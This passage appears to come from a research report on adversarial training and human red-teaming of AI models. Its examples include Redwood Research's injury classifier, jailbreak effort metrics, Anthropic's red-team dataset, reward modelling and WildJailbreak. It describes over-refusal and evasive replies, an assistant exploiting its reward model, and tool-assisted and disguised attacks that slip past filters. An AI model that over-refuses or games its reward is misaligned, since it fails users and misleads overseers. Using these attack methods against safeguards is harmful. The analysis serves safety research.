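| After three | 75.5 | 87.1 | 84.4 | 96.6 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the first round, which used about 1,600 training examples. The fooling rate fell by 24 points after that round and by only one point after the second. On statements that replace both the group and another key word with emoji, accuracy rose from 3% to more than 70%. The model kept its performance on ordinary text throughout.

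The later data may still have been useful, even though scores stayed flat after that. By the last round, the old substitutions no longer fooled the model, and annotators had moved on to irony and mockery. HatemojiCheck consists of simple, direct statements, so it can't measure progress on those. The emoji test sets do include the later rounds, and scores on them didn't improve either. But those sets contain only 593 entries and the researchers trained each model only once, so a gain of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed.

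## Can human attackers remove rare, serious failures?

Most of the projects so far tried to reduce how often a model makes mistakes. For some systems that isn't enough, because a single mistake could be a disaster. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim of avoiding even one catastrophic failure in use while the model still does its ordinary job well. Such failures may be too rare to turn up in testing, or occur only on kinds of input that nobody thought to test.

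### How many samples does a rare failure need?

Suppose a system fails on each input with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* random inputs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. As *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains for side effects in small medical trials, setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test:

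(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 inputs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This approximation, the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million takes three million inputs without a failure, and somebody has to check each result. Even then, a system just under that limit would fail about a thousand times in a billion uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that safety test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

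The rule also assumes that the test inputs resemble the ones the system will receive later. An attacker breaks that assumption, however large the test sample was.

### A story writer that mustn't hurt anyone

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to reach very high reliability on a deliberately simple task. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must not introduce an injury to any character. Illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut all count. These fictional injuries stand in for a real catastrophe. People can recognise them fairly easily, but no program can settle whether one has occurred.

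The writing model had learned from fan fiction. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that each new sentence contained an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system threw the sentence away and generated another, up to 100 times.

A lower threshold blocks more injuries, but it also blocks more harmless sentences and could make the stories worse. To measure the effect on quality, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. If people preferred the filtered sentences 50% of the time, that would mean filtering did no damage. The researchers picked the lowest threshold that kept this rate above 48% with 95% confidence.

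At that threshold, the system rejected any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%, including roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. People still preferred the filtered text 49% to 50% of the time. A story can continue in many ways, so there is usually another acceptable sentence. In the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler guessed that such a strict filter would cause a real loss of quality on a task with fewer good answers.

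### Where the attacks came from

Ziegler and colleagues trained a baseline classifier on ordinary story snippets and then attacked it in three ways.

| Source | Training examples | Labelled as injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets | 166,210 | 10% |
| Contractors without a tool | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors with an editing tool | 4,904 | 62% |

In the first round, contractors wrote both the story and its last sentence. They could see the classifier's score, and could submit a snippet once it scored below 5% if they believed it described an injury. The labels often didn't match the contractors' judgments, much as verifiers rejected half of the apparent errors in the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*.

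Next, the language model GPT-3 rewrote the contractors' snippets with new names and details. People labelled the versions that got past the classifier.

In the third round, contractors started from a violent snippet and edited it with a tool. Like the tool that Wallace and colleagues built for trivia writers, it highlighted the words that most affected the score. Contractors could also click a word to see plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score.

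In one recorded attack, the narrator of the original snippet expects to search more than a hundred bodies in a building, and the classifier puts the chance of an injury at 67%. After 15 minutes of edits, the score is 6.6%. A clause added by hand raises it to 11%, and more replacements lower it again. After 22 minutes, the narrator is ready to go "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies". The attacker submits the snippet a minute later with a score of 0.2%. The tool had made the injury harder for both the classifier and a person to detect.

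The researchers then trained three more classifiers, adding one source of attacks at a time. They removed an equal number of ordinary snippets at each step, so the amount of training data stayed the same.

### What changed and what didn't

The table compares the baseline with the classifier trained on all three kinds of attack. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Baseline | After adversarial training |
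|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in 100,033 ordinary snippets | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated failure rate of the filtered writer | 0.0030% (0–0.0070%) | 0.0022% (0–0.0056%) |
| Harmless snippets blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Preference for filtered text | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| Contractor time per successful attack, with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Contractor time per successful attack, without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

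On ordinary text, the filter cut the injury rate from 2.4% to a few thousandths of a percent. This reduction came from the strict threshold, since the baseline classifier did about as well as the adversarially trained one.

The test was too small to detect a moderate improvement. If adversarial training had halved a failure rate of 0.003%, the researchers would have needed roughly 770,000 filtered sentences from each system for even a 50% chance of a statistically significant difference. Unclear labels also matter at rates this low. In one of the final classifier's two misses, a man "didn't look so good" the last time someone saw him, but he may just have been drunk. The other mentions a past life, which implies that somebody once died.

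Looking for failures was much faster than waiting for them to appear. At the baseline's rate, a failure turns up about once in 33,000 filtered sentences. Reading that many at ten seconds each would take more than 90 hours, while a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes to find one. The two methods don't find the same failures, though, because contractors could write sentences that the story model would almost never produce.

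Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed per successful attack, with or without the tool. The main comparison was fairly careful. Each day for 14 days, each contractor attacked a randomly assigned classifier without knowing which one it was, and other people checked the results. The researchers divided the total working time by the number of successful attacks, so the figures include time spent on failed attempts.

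The new training seems to have removed some weak spots rather than just moved them. Attacks designed for earlier classifiers often failed against the final one. Attacks designed for the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining failures were old ones that training hadn't fixed, as in the third round of *Adversarial NLI*.

### What Redwood reconsidered

A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) said that the tone of its original announcement had been "too positive". The team had hoped to build a system that never produced an injury, as far as they could tell, but they "fell well short of that target."

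Some of the remaining failures were blatant. Using the editing tool, one researcher took about 40 minutes to write a sentence that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and then turns to patrol boats and night-time spying. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass. The contractors' later examples were mostly much milder. In a typical one, a character who has just slit someone's throat says a friend made it look easy the day before, which only hints at a second victim.

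Redwood Research blames its own instructions for this. It had asked contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases. It had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, which let contractors keep using the same few tactics. Surge AI, which supplied some of the contractors, describes a story that used one of these tactics. Jackie must press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and then the timer runs out. Once a tactic worked, contractors would "double down" and try related ones.

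A follow-up check suggests that the classifier had learned little about injuries from these examples. With a cutoff of 50% instead of 0.2%, it called more than 99% of the tool-assisted validation examples harmless, although people had labelled about two-thirds of them as describing injuries. Training had apparently raised the scores of such texts just enough to exceed the 0.2% cutoff. Redwood suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the attacks, without becoming more robust to other texts.

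The team doesn't regard the project as proof that the method fails, because the classifier was small (304 million parameters) and more frequent retraining on worse failures might have worked better. That's fair, but the experiment doesn't provide much evidence for the method either.

### What does a doubling of attack time show?

If one failure is unacceptable, doubling the average time per successful attack from 13 to 26 minutes is a small step. The average contractor would still succeed about 18 times in an eight-hour day, down from about 37. The time would have to double 13 times from the original 13 minutes before one success took roughly a full working year.

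An average is also a poor measure of how hard the first failure was to find. Suppose an attacker spends five hours discovering a trick and then five more using it to produce a failure every five minutes. That makes about 60 failures in ten hours, or one every ten minutes, even though the first took five hours. Someone trying to prevent any failure at all would want the five-hour figure, which the published averages don't include.

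The result also depends on who is attacking. Redwood trained the final classifier on its contractors' tactics, then used its contractors to measure robustness. The improvement might be smaller against attackers with different habits. Ziegler told Filan that the contractors used only "a handful of different strategies" and that others almost certainly exist. The researcher's exploding-eyes attack supports this, because it used the same tool as the contractors but produced a much worse failure. The confidence intervals can't account for kinds of attacker who weren't in the experiment.

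Practice and pay are smaller problems for the comparison. Contractors improve with practice, but the random daily assignment spread that improvement across the classifiers. Hourly pay gives them little reason to hurry, which may inflate the times, but probably by a similar factor for each classifier. The twofold ratio is therefore more reliable than either the 13-minute or the 26-minute figure.

The doubling could even understate the progress. In a small blinded comparison, a researcher rated ten attacks on each classifier, and the attacks on the adversarially trained classifiers tended to be less severe. Perhaps blatant failures became much harder to find while borderline ones became only a little harder. But nobody measured how long it took to find a blatant failure before the training, so there is no baseline for the 40 minutes it took afterwards.

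### Later measures of attack effort

Evaluators now compare chatbots' safeguards by how much effort it takes to break them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) measures how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. For requests about biological misuse, experts needed 10 minutes for one leading system and more than 7 hours for another, with the two systems released six months apart. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

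That 40-fold difference is far larger than Redwood's doubling, but it compares two different kinds of attack. The 10-minute attack used a vulnerability that was already public, and the 7-hour one was new. If someone published the 7-hour attack, the next person might need only minutes to repeat it, until the developer fixed the vulnerability. Attack time measures how long it takes to find an attack, so it can drop suddenly without any change to the model.

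The time needed to find a universal jailbreak also varies with the type of harmful request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, a difference that a single number for the model would hide. A universal jailbreak has to work on many requests, so even when one takes a long time to find, an attacker may get a first harmful answer much sooner. The institute found that some models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

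*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) measures effort in dollars. FAR.AI's software automatically combines known attack techniques and estimates the cost of finding a combination that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5. The software found no such combination for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI puts the likely cost above $14,000. Using the same software on every model removes the differences between human attackers, but tests only the techniques built into it. For some models, jailbreaking expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. FAR.AI describes its results as a floor and says they don't show that a model is secure.

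### Attack effort isn't a failure rate

None of these measures shows how often a failure will happen in ordinary use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about automated red-teaming, which shifts testing towards inputs that cause failures and so doesn't measure how common those inputs are. The same applies to human attackers. The paper's own method can estimate very small probabilities, but for artificial prompts, not for what users will type.

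Jones and colleagues use a small sample of queries to forecast the risk across a much larger number. They estimate the probability that each query produces a harmful answer, even if it nearly always produces a safe one, then fit a curve to the ten riskiest queries and extrapolate. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That's useful for planning, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a failure that must never happen, and the method can miss dangers when the small sample contains no sign of them.

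Large samples of real use have limits too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They expected to detect new misbehaviours only at rates of about 0.003% or higher, which is roughly the rate at which Redwood's filter was already failing. One known misbehaviour turned out to be 21 times as common as they had predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 instead of 1.7, mainly because the simulation didn't fully match the conditions of real use.

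## What does a language model learn from red-team conversations?

Harm is harder to define for a general chatbot than for Redwood Research's story writer. A chatbot can answer a hostile question in many acceptable ways, and people disagree about which replies are harmful. An attack can also be spread over several messages, none of which looks like an attack on its own.

Free text also makes it harder to turn an attack into training data. In *Adversarial NLI*, every attack came with its intended label. But someone who provokes a chatbot into a harmful reply has shown only what it shouldn't say, so developers have to get a better reply from somewhere else.

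### Attacking the chatbot itself

Dinan and colleagues had asked people to write offensive messages that a classifier would miss. A year later, in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to provoke chatbots into giving unsafe replies. The workers held 14-message conversations with several chatbots. After each reply, they estimated how much of the population would consider it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half or over half. Three other people then checked the labels.

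Many workers began by swearing at the chatbots, but existing classifiers already caught swearing. When new instructions suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics, the workers wrote less offensive messages and got more offensive replies. The finished dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations, in which roughly a quarter of the chatbots' replies count as offensive.

Longer conversations helped the attackers. Each further message raised the odds of a confirmed unsafe reply by about 15%, so the odds were roughly five times as high at the end of a conversation as at the chatbot's first reply. Xu and colleagues think workers were discovering each chatbot's weaknesses as they went. The chatbots may have contributed by often copying what the other speaker had said.

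The researchers used the conversations to train a classifier that checks each message in context. If the classifier flags a message, the system changes the subject to a randomly chosen harmless topic.

They also tried to make the chatbot safe without a separate classifier. Wherever a classifier flagged a message or its reply in the chatbot's ordinary training data, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. But that classifier had trained only on older data, so the retrained chatbot learned nothing from the new conversations.

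The table shows how each system replied to 180 held-out adversarial conversations, and how often it changed the subject when people were just chatting.

| System | Acceptable replies to attacks | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 55.0% | – |
| Chatbot retrained to change the subject | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| Chatbot with the 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| Chatbot with a newer classifier, older data | 87.2% | 2.6% |
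| Chatbot with a classifier trained on the new conversations too | 94.4% | 0.3% |

Training on the new conversations cut the number of unsafe replies from 23 to 10. The test came from the same collection, so it measured robustness only to conversations similar to those used in training. On three older tests of offensive messages, the classifier scored 1.5 to 2 points lower than one of the same size that hadn't trained on the new conversations.

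Xu and colleagues conclude that adversarial writing mattered more than conversational context, because a classifier that saw only the latest message got most of the improvement. This shows that context added little, but the classifier had also trained on the same chatbots' messages, which could also explain the improvement. Comparing it with a classifier trained on labelled but friendly conversations with those chatbots would have shown how much the adversarial writing contributed.

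The low rate of false alarms is more surprising, because Dinan and colleagues' adversarial training had raised that rate. This may be because the new training data includes 42,049 safe messages from the same hostile conversations. Dinan and colleagues had taken their safe messages from friendly chats, which looked nothing like the attacks.

### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, collected a much larger dataset. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* describes 38,961 attacks by 324 crowd workers in the United States. Their task was to make an AI assistant "behave badly" on any topic they liked. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by those ratings about 35% of attacks succeeded.

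The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of twelve versions of the assistant, without telling them which. There were four types, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters).

About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some were much better at it than others. Controlling for these differences hardly changed the comparison between model versions, but it can't make up for the kinds of attack that the workers didn't try. Anthropic's own staff found successful kinds that aren't in the dataset, and no worker asked for harmful code, although the models were trained partly on code.

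The researchers let each worker decide what counted as "harmful". To measure agreement, they had three reviewers rate the success of 1,000 of the attacks. Agreement among the attacker and the reviewers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.32 on the five-point scale. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55. For comparison, kappa on the *Adversarial NLI* test sets was about 0.7.

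Some disagreement about whether an attack succeeded is hard to avoid. The assistant sometimes gave out personal details, such as addresses, that it seemed to have made up, and people can reasonably differ on whether that counts. A crowd worker also may not know whether instructions for making something dangerous would work.

### From a conversation to a reward

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how Anthropic trained on red-team conversations without needing anyone to write correct replies.

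1. A worker sends a message, and the assistant generates two replies.
2. The worker picks the more harmful reply, and the conversation continues from there.
3. A second model, the preference model, learns to give the rejected (less harmful) reply a higher score.
4. The assistant writes new replies, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely.

Suppose a worker asks for help with a bank robbery. Reply A gives some advice and reply B declines. The worker picks A as more harmful, so B counts as the better reply. If the preference model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.2, its estimated probability that B is better is

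P = 1 / (1 + e^(1.0 − 0.2)) ≈ 0.31

Training reduces a loss, which *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gives as

loss = ln(1 + e^(score of worse reply − score of better reply))

The loss equals −ln P, which here is ln(1 + e^0.8), or about 1.17. If training moves the scores to 0.1 for A and 1.1 for B, P rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

The preference model's loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores, so scores of −5 and −4 would give the same loss as 0.1 and 1.1. The model can therefore learn from two bad replies, as long as one is worse, but that comparison alone doesn't teach it that both are bad.

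In the last step, the assistant's reward is the preference model's score minus a small penalty for moving away from its original behaviour:

reward = score − 0.001 × *D*

*D* measures how far the assistant's distribution of replies has moved. It was typically below 100, so the penalty was under 0.1. A reply with a score of 1.1 and a *D* of 50 gets 1.05 after the penalty. Training used 137,000 prompts from the conversations (both red-team and ordinary requests for help) and another 369,000 written by a language model.

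The reward is only a prediction of how people would judge a response, and reinforcement learning can exploit its mistakes. To test for this, Bai and colleagues trained separate preference models on two halves of their data, used one as the reward and checked the results with the other. The two models' scores were similar until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model scored the assistant higher than the second, a sign that the assistant was learning to score well on the first model in particular.

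### Training on a corrected reply

Developers can also show a model an attack along with a good reply and train it to imitate the reply. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to that reply. If a reply has three words, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 in turn, the whole reply has a probability of 0.08 and the loss is about 2.5. This method is simpler, but somebody has to supply a good reply.

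*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* found that preference models were much better than imitation at picking the better answer when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries. The two did about equally well when an answer was simply right or wrong, as with computer code. Harmfulness is usually a matter of degree, which suggests that preference models would do better there too, though none of these tests used red-team conversations.

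Training a model to imitate the preferred replies in comparison data can make it less safe. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a Llama 2 model trained on the preferred replies from public safety datasets, including Anthropic's. It complied with 66.0% of a set of direct harmful requests, compared with 59.1% for a model trained with no safety data. This is probably because a preferred reply may only be the less harmful of two bad ones, which the auditors of Anthropic's dataset found to be common. The model resisted one collection of jailbreaks better than the model with no safety data, complying with 27.3% rather than 66.0%, but its training data included prompts from that collection.

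### What the training changed

The clearest comparison comes from Bai and colleagues, who trained assistants with and without red-team data. Those trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke than those trained on both helpfulness and red-team data, which were much less harmful and still very helpful. For the larger models, the training did little or no damage to general abilities such as programming and answering trivia questions.

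The random assignment in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* shows how each type of assistant held up against human attackers.

| Type of assistant | Workers' own ratings | Preference model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model with one example conversation | Baseline | Baseline |
| Same model with 14 examples of good behaviour | No clear difference from baseline | Little difference from baseline |
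| Best-scoring of 16 replies | Hardest to attack | Hardest to attack, or tied |
| Reinforcement learning | No clear trend with size | Harder to attack as size increases |

The 14 examples had looked effective on a fixed set of prompts but made no clear difference when people tried to fool the model. So a fixed test can make a chatbot look much safer than it is in conversation.

The paper's main finding, that assistants trained with reinforcement learning get harder to attack as they get larger, needs more caution. It is based on scores from the preference model, which these assistants were trained to maximise, and the workers' ratings don't show the same trend. The workers may have rated too inconsistently to detect it, but larger assistants may also just be better at getting high scores. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that the scores favour these assistants by design, and they still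 found many harmful replies from every type of assistant.

Choosing the best of 16 replies gave the strongest protection, but the researchers thought this was often because the replies were evasive.

### Why a safer model can be less useful

Many of Anthropic's earlier assistants gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive. Some recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure. This is over-refusal or close to it, and Bai and colleagues trace it partly to how they collected the data.

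In a red-team conversation, "I can't answer that" is nearly always a safe reply, and models learn it easily. Being helpful takes much more skill, so an assistant trained to be both harmless and helpful can reach its maximum harmlessness score early, while its helpfulness is still mediocre.

Asking workers to pick the more harmful reply made this worse. It let them explore how badly an assistant could behave, but it also made each conversation more harmful as it went on. After the first turn, the preference model's training data rarely included a very good response to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues recommend having workers choose the better reply instead, though when they had tried this, workers found it confusing to provoke harm and reward harmlessness at the same time, and made mistakes.

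Red-team data and helpfulness data also reward opposite things. A preference model trained only on red-team comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply, and one trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply. This is probably because the less harmful reply in a red-team conversation is often the less informative one. A model that learns to prefer less information will favor the less helpful reply to an ordinary request. This resembles the reverse shortcuts that Gururangan and colleagues warned about, except that this shortcut makes the assistant unhelpful rather than inaccurate.

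Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness data largely solved this problem for the preference model, especially in larger models. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times its usual weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model but by only 1.5% in the largest. They reduced the problem in the assistant by using a larger share of ordinary requests in reinforcement learning.

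Bai and colleagues suggest that the preference model may first classify the conversation and then apply different standards to each kind. That is sensible if the model detects harmful intent, but it could be detecting only the typical features of red-team conversations. Red-team prompts are fairly easy to distinguish from ordinary requests. A simple detector that used a language model's internal activations, and was given only ten harmful prompts, separated the two with an AUC of 0.94.

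### Adding harmless look-alikes

One remedy is to train on harmless requests that look harmful. *WildTeaming at Scale* introduces WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts and replies that covers four kinds of request. Some are directly harmful, others hide a harmful request inside an elaborate story or set of instructions, and each of these two kinds has a harmless counterpart. For example, a question about how to "eliminate" bacteria from raw sushi contains an alarming word but is harmless. Language models wrote the prompts, but the disguises came from tricks in real chat logs, by users who had not been hired to attack a model.

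The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on different parts of the dataset, always mixed with the same general training data. The last column uses jailbreaks that people had written for other purposes. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Safety data | Complies with direct harmful requests | Complies with disguised harmful requests | Refuses disguised harmless requests | Complies with jailbreaks from another source |
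|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 66.0% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 36.7% |
| Direct requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 43.7% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 16.0% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 14.0% |

When its safety data contained only harmful requests, the model refused more than half of disguised harmless requests. It had apparently learned to treat an elaborate disguise itself as a reason to refuse. Adding harmless counterparts to the data cut the refusal rate to 1.6%, but the model also complied slightly more often with disguised harmful requests.

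Judging by the last column, the look-alikes also made the model safer. The model trained only on harmful requests was almost perfect on disguises like those in its training data, but it complied with 36.7% of the jailbreaks from other sources. Adding the harmless requests reduced this to 14.0%, perhaps because the model could no longer rely on the prompt's style and had to pay more attention to the request. The paired edits in the hate speech project on Dynabench worked in a similar way.

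Some tests miss over-refusal. In the model trained on harmful requests, it showed up only on harmless requests that were disguised. On direct questions that sound dangerous but aren't, that model refused 10.0%, hardly more than the 8.4% refused by the model with no safety data.

Researchers now use the same idea for AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just talk. *StepSafe* (2026) describes 512 red-teamed examples of agents breaking safety rules, each paired with a harmless counterpart. The red-teaming focused on violations that agents rarely committed in recorded runs. For instance, it made failures to respond properly to an incident 3.2 times as common among the unsafe training examples.

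### Do the failures move?

Some evidence suggests that what models learn from these conversations carries over to new attacks. Anthropic's preference model gave clearly lower scores to the harmful replies from another company's chatbots in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. The model trained on all of WildJailbreak also resisted most jailbreaks from another source.

But paid attackers may not prepare a model well for the most determined users. *WildTeaming at Scale* used GPT-4 to identify the tricks in different sets of prompts. The paid attackers' prompts in Anthropic's dataset contained 1.8 tricks on average, while attacks from real chat logs contained 6.3. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the researchers kept only chat-log prompts that got harmful replies from a lightly trained model. Even so, a model trained only on the simpler attacks would have little practice with the elaborate ones.

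Defences can also fail in longer conversations. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), at least six people attacked each of several defences over multiple turns and got past them. One of the defences included training the model to refuse partway through an answer. The researchers caution that this was not a fair comparison between people and automated attacks, because the people could take several turns and the automated attacks had only one, though some automated attacks had access to the model's internals.

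Models can be even more vulnerable in languages other than English. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, used software to attack several models and found them 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English than after one. In other languages, they were up to 195% more vulnerable than after one English turn. For example, if attacks succeeded 10% of the time after one English turn, they would succeed 17% of the time after five and up to about 30% of the time in another language.

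This evidence doesn't prove that safety training moved the failures to long conversations and other languages. The models may always have been weak there, and the only way to find out is to run the same attacks on the models from before safety training. Developers need to know because they would use wider data to fix failures that training didn't reach, but would have to change the training itself to fix failures that it created.

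Anthropic's 2022 work can't show whether repeated attacks would have closed the gaps, because its red-team loop barely ran more than once. Of about 44,000 red-team comparisons in the training data, 42,000 came from the original assistant and 2,000 from versions that chose the best of several replies. None came from assistants trained with reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues updated those assistants roughly every week, but the new human feedback they used was all about helpfulness.

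### What developers disclose

Anthropic published its 2022 red-team attacks and explained how it had trained on them, which is unusual. According to *WildTeaming at Scale*, in 2024 no frontier model's safety training data was public, even if anyone could download the model's weights. Ganguli and colleagues explain that companies hesitate to share such data because it contains offensive material, it can embarrass the developer, and other people could use it to train a more harmful model.

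Several documents from 2026 present human red-teaming as a form of testing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports on internal and external attempts to break the models' cybersecurity safeguards. A June card from Anthropic lists external red-teaming and a live bug bounty in its section on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents Microsoft's alliance with universities and regional experts as a way to identify new risks and improve security testing.

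It is harder to find out whether the successful attacks later become training data. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists as undisclosed the training data and methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a model that resists its red-teamers has become robust or has already trained on attacks by the same people.

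## What does a human adversary cost, and what makes one productive?

People have to write the attacks on a model, whether developers use them for testing or training, and the work gets slower and more expensive as models improve. Nie and colleagues published detailed timings for their three rounds of natural language inference examples.

### Hours per example

The first two rows of the table are Nie and colleagues' own figures, and the rest are calculated from their data.

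| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per confirmed error | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s |
| Median time per confirmed error | 125 s | 189 s | 157 s |
| Hours for 10,000, at the mean time | 553 | 987 | 789 |
| Examples written per confirmed error | 5.5 | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| Hours for 10,000, counting every attempt | about 890 | about 1,910 | about 1,430 |

The published times seem to leave out some of the work. They cover an annotator's tries on one passage, which averaged 3.4 in round 1 and 6.4 in each later round. But annotators wrote 5.5 examples for every confirmed error in round 1 and about 12 in the later rounds. The missing tries were presumably on passages that never produced a confirmed error. If each took as long as the others, the actual time per confirmed error was 60% to 94% higher than the published mean.

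Neither estimate appears to include the verifiers' work. At least two people judged every apparent error, and only about half of those in round 2 passed. Each confirmed error in that round therefore took, on average, at least about four judgments besides the writing.

The apparent speed-up in round 3 comes mostly from the new kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages, the mean time was 337 seconds, only 5% less than in round 2. Annotators needed more tries (7.4) but spent about 46 seconds on each instead of 56, perhaps because they had more practice.

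### Dollars per example

In their randomised trial, Kaushik and colleagues paid workers $0.75 for five questions. In pilot studies, this took two to three minutes, so the pay came to at least $15 an hour. Workers in the two adversarial groups also got $0.15 for each question that the model answered wrongly.

Suppose a worker writes *n* questions and a share *p* of them fool the model. The questions cost 0.15*n* dollars, the bonuses cost 0.15*pn*, and *pn* questions succeed. Dividing the total by the number of successes gives

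cost per fooling question = 0.15/*p* + 0.15 dollars

Each successful example costs $0.90 at a fooling rate of 20% and $3.15 at 5%. At 1.86%, the rate in Bartolo and colleagues' smaller trial, it would cost $8.21. The bonus per success is fixed, but the cost also includes base pay for the failed attempts, which are more frequent when the model is better.

These figures don't include verification. If half of the apparent errors fail the check, as in the later rounds of natural language inference, $0.90 becomes $1.80 and $3.15 becomes $6.30, not counting the checkers' pay. The cost rises as a model improves, both because the model is harder to fool and because bad questions tend to make up a larger share of the apparent errors.

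The bonus also gave workers little reason to try hard, because careful attacks paid better only if they took little extra time. A worker who wrote five quick questions in three minutes and never fooled the model earned $15 an hour. One who spent six minutes on five questions and fooled it twice got $1.05, or $10.50 an hour. Even fooling it all five times in six minutes would only have matched the $15 rate.

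The trial's datasets contain 31,058 questions that fooled a model, which implies fooling rates of roughly 27% for BERT and 35% for ELECTRA. By the formula, each question that fooled BERT cost about $0.70, and each one that fooled ELECTRA cost about $0.58. Base pay for all 150,000 questions comes to about $22,500 and the bonuses to about $4,700. The whole project took seven months and cost around $50,000, so nearly half of the money went on other things, such as pilot studies, checking and discarded work.

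Keeping the failed attempts makes adversarial data much cheaper. With bonuses included, an average question from the adversarial groups cost about $0.20, compared with $0.15 for a standard one. In the same trial, a random mixture of successes and failures was also better training data than successes alone on most unrelated tests. A developer who wants training data therefore has little reason to pay only for successes, but a test set meant to contain only confirmed errors still costs the full price because it can't include the failures. Adversarial examples were relatively more expensive in Wallace and colleagues' 20-round study, at about twice the cost of standard ones.

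### What different rewards encourage

Kaushik and colleagues paid the bonus as soon as the model was wrong, so a worker could earn as much from a vague question as from a good one. To guard against this, they discarded all the work of anyone who failed too many checks. Nie and colleagues paid a standard rate and added the bonus only for errors that other people confirmed. This removes most of the reward for bad labels, but a worker can still repeat the same valid trick.

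Cash bonuses aren't always necessary. Dinan and colleagues gave workers points with no cash value, and the workers still beat the first classifier most of the time. Their scores fell as the classifier improved, and it's hard to know whether a cash bonus would have kept them trying longer.

*CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) used a game with more elaborate rewards. Players wrote yes/no questions or statements, such as "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese", then marked the model's answer as right or wrong. Beating the model earned 5 points, plus 4 for each of two suggested phrases the player used. Losing earned 3. Workers received $4.40 for every 300 points, so a win with both phrases was worth 19 cents and a loss about 4 cents. Unlike a plain bonus, the points for using suggested phrases gave the researchers some control over the subject matter.

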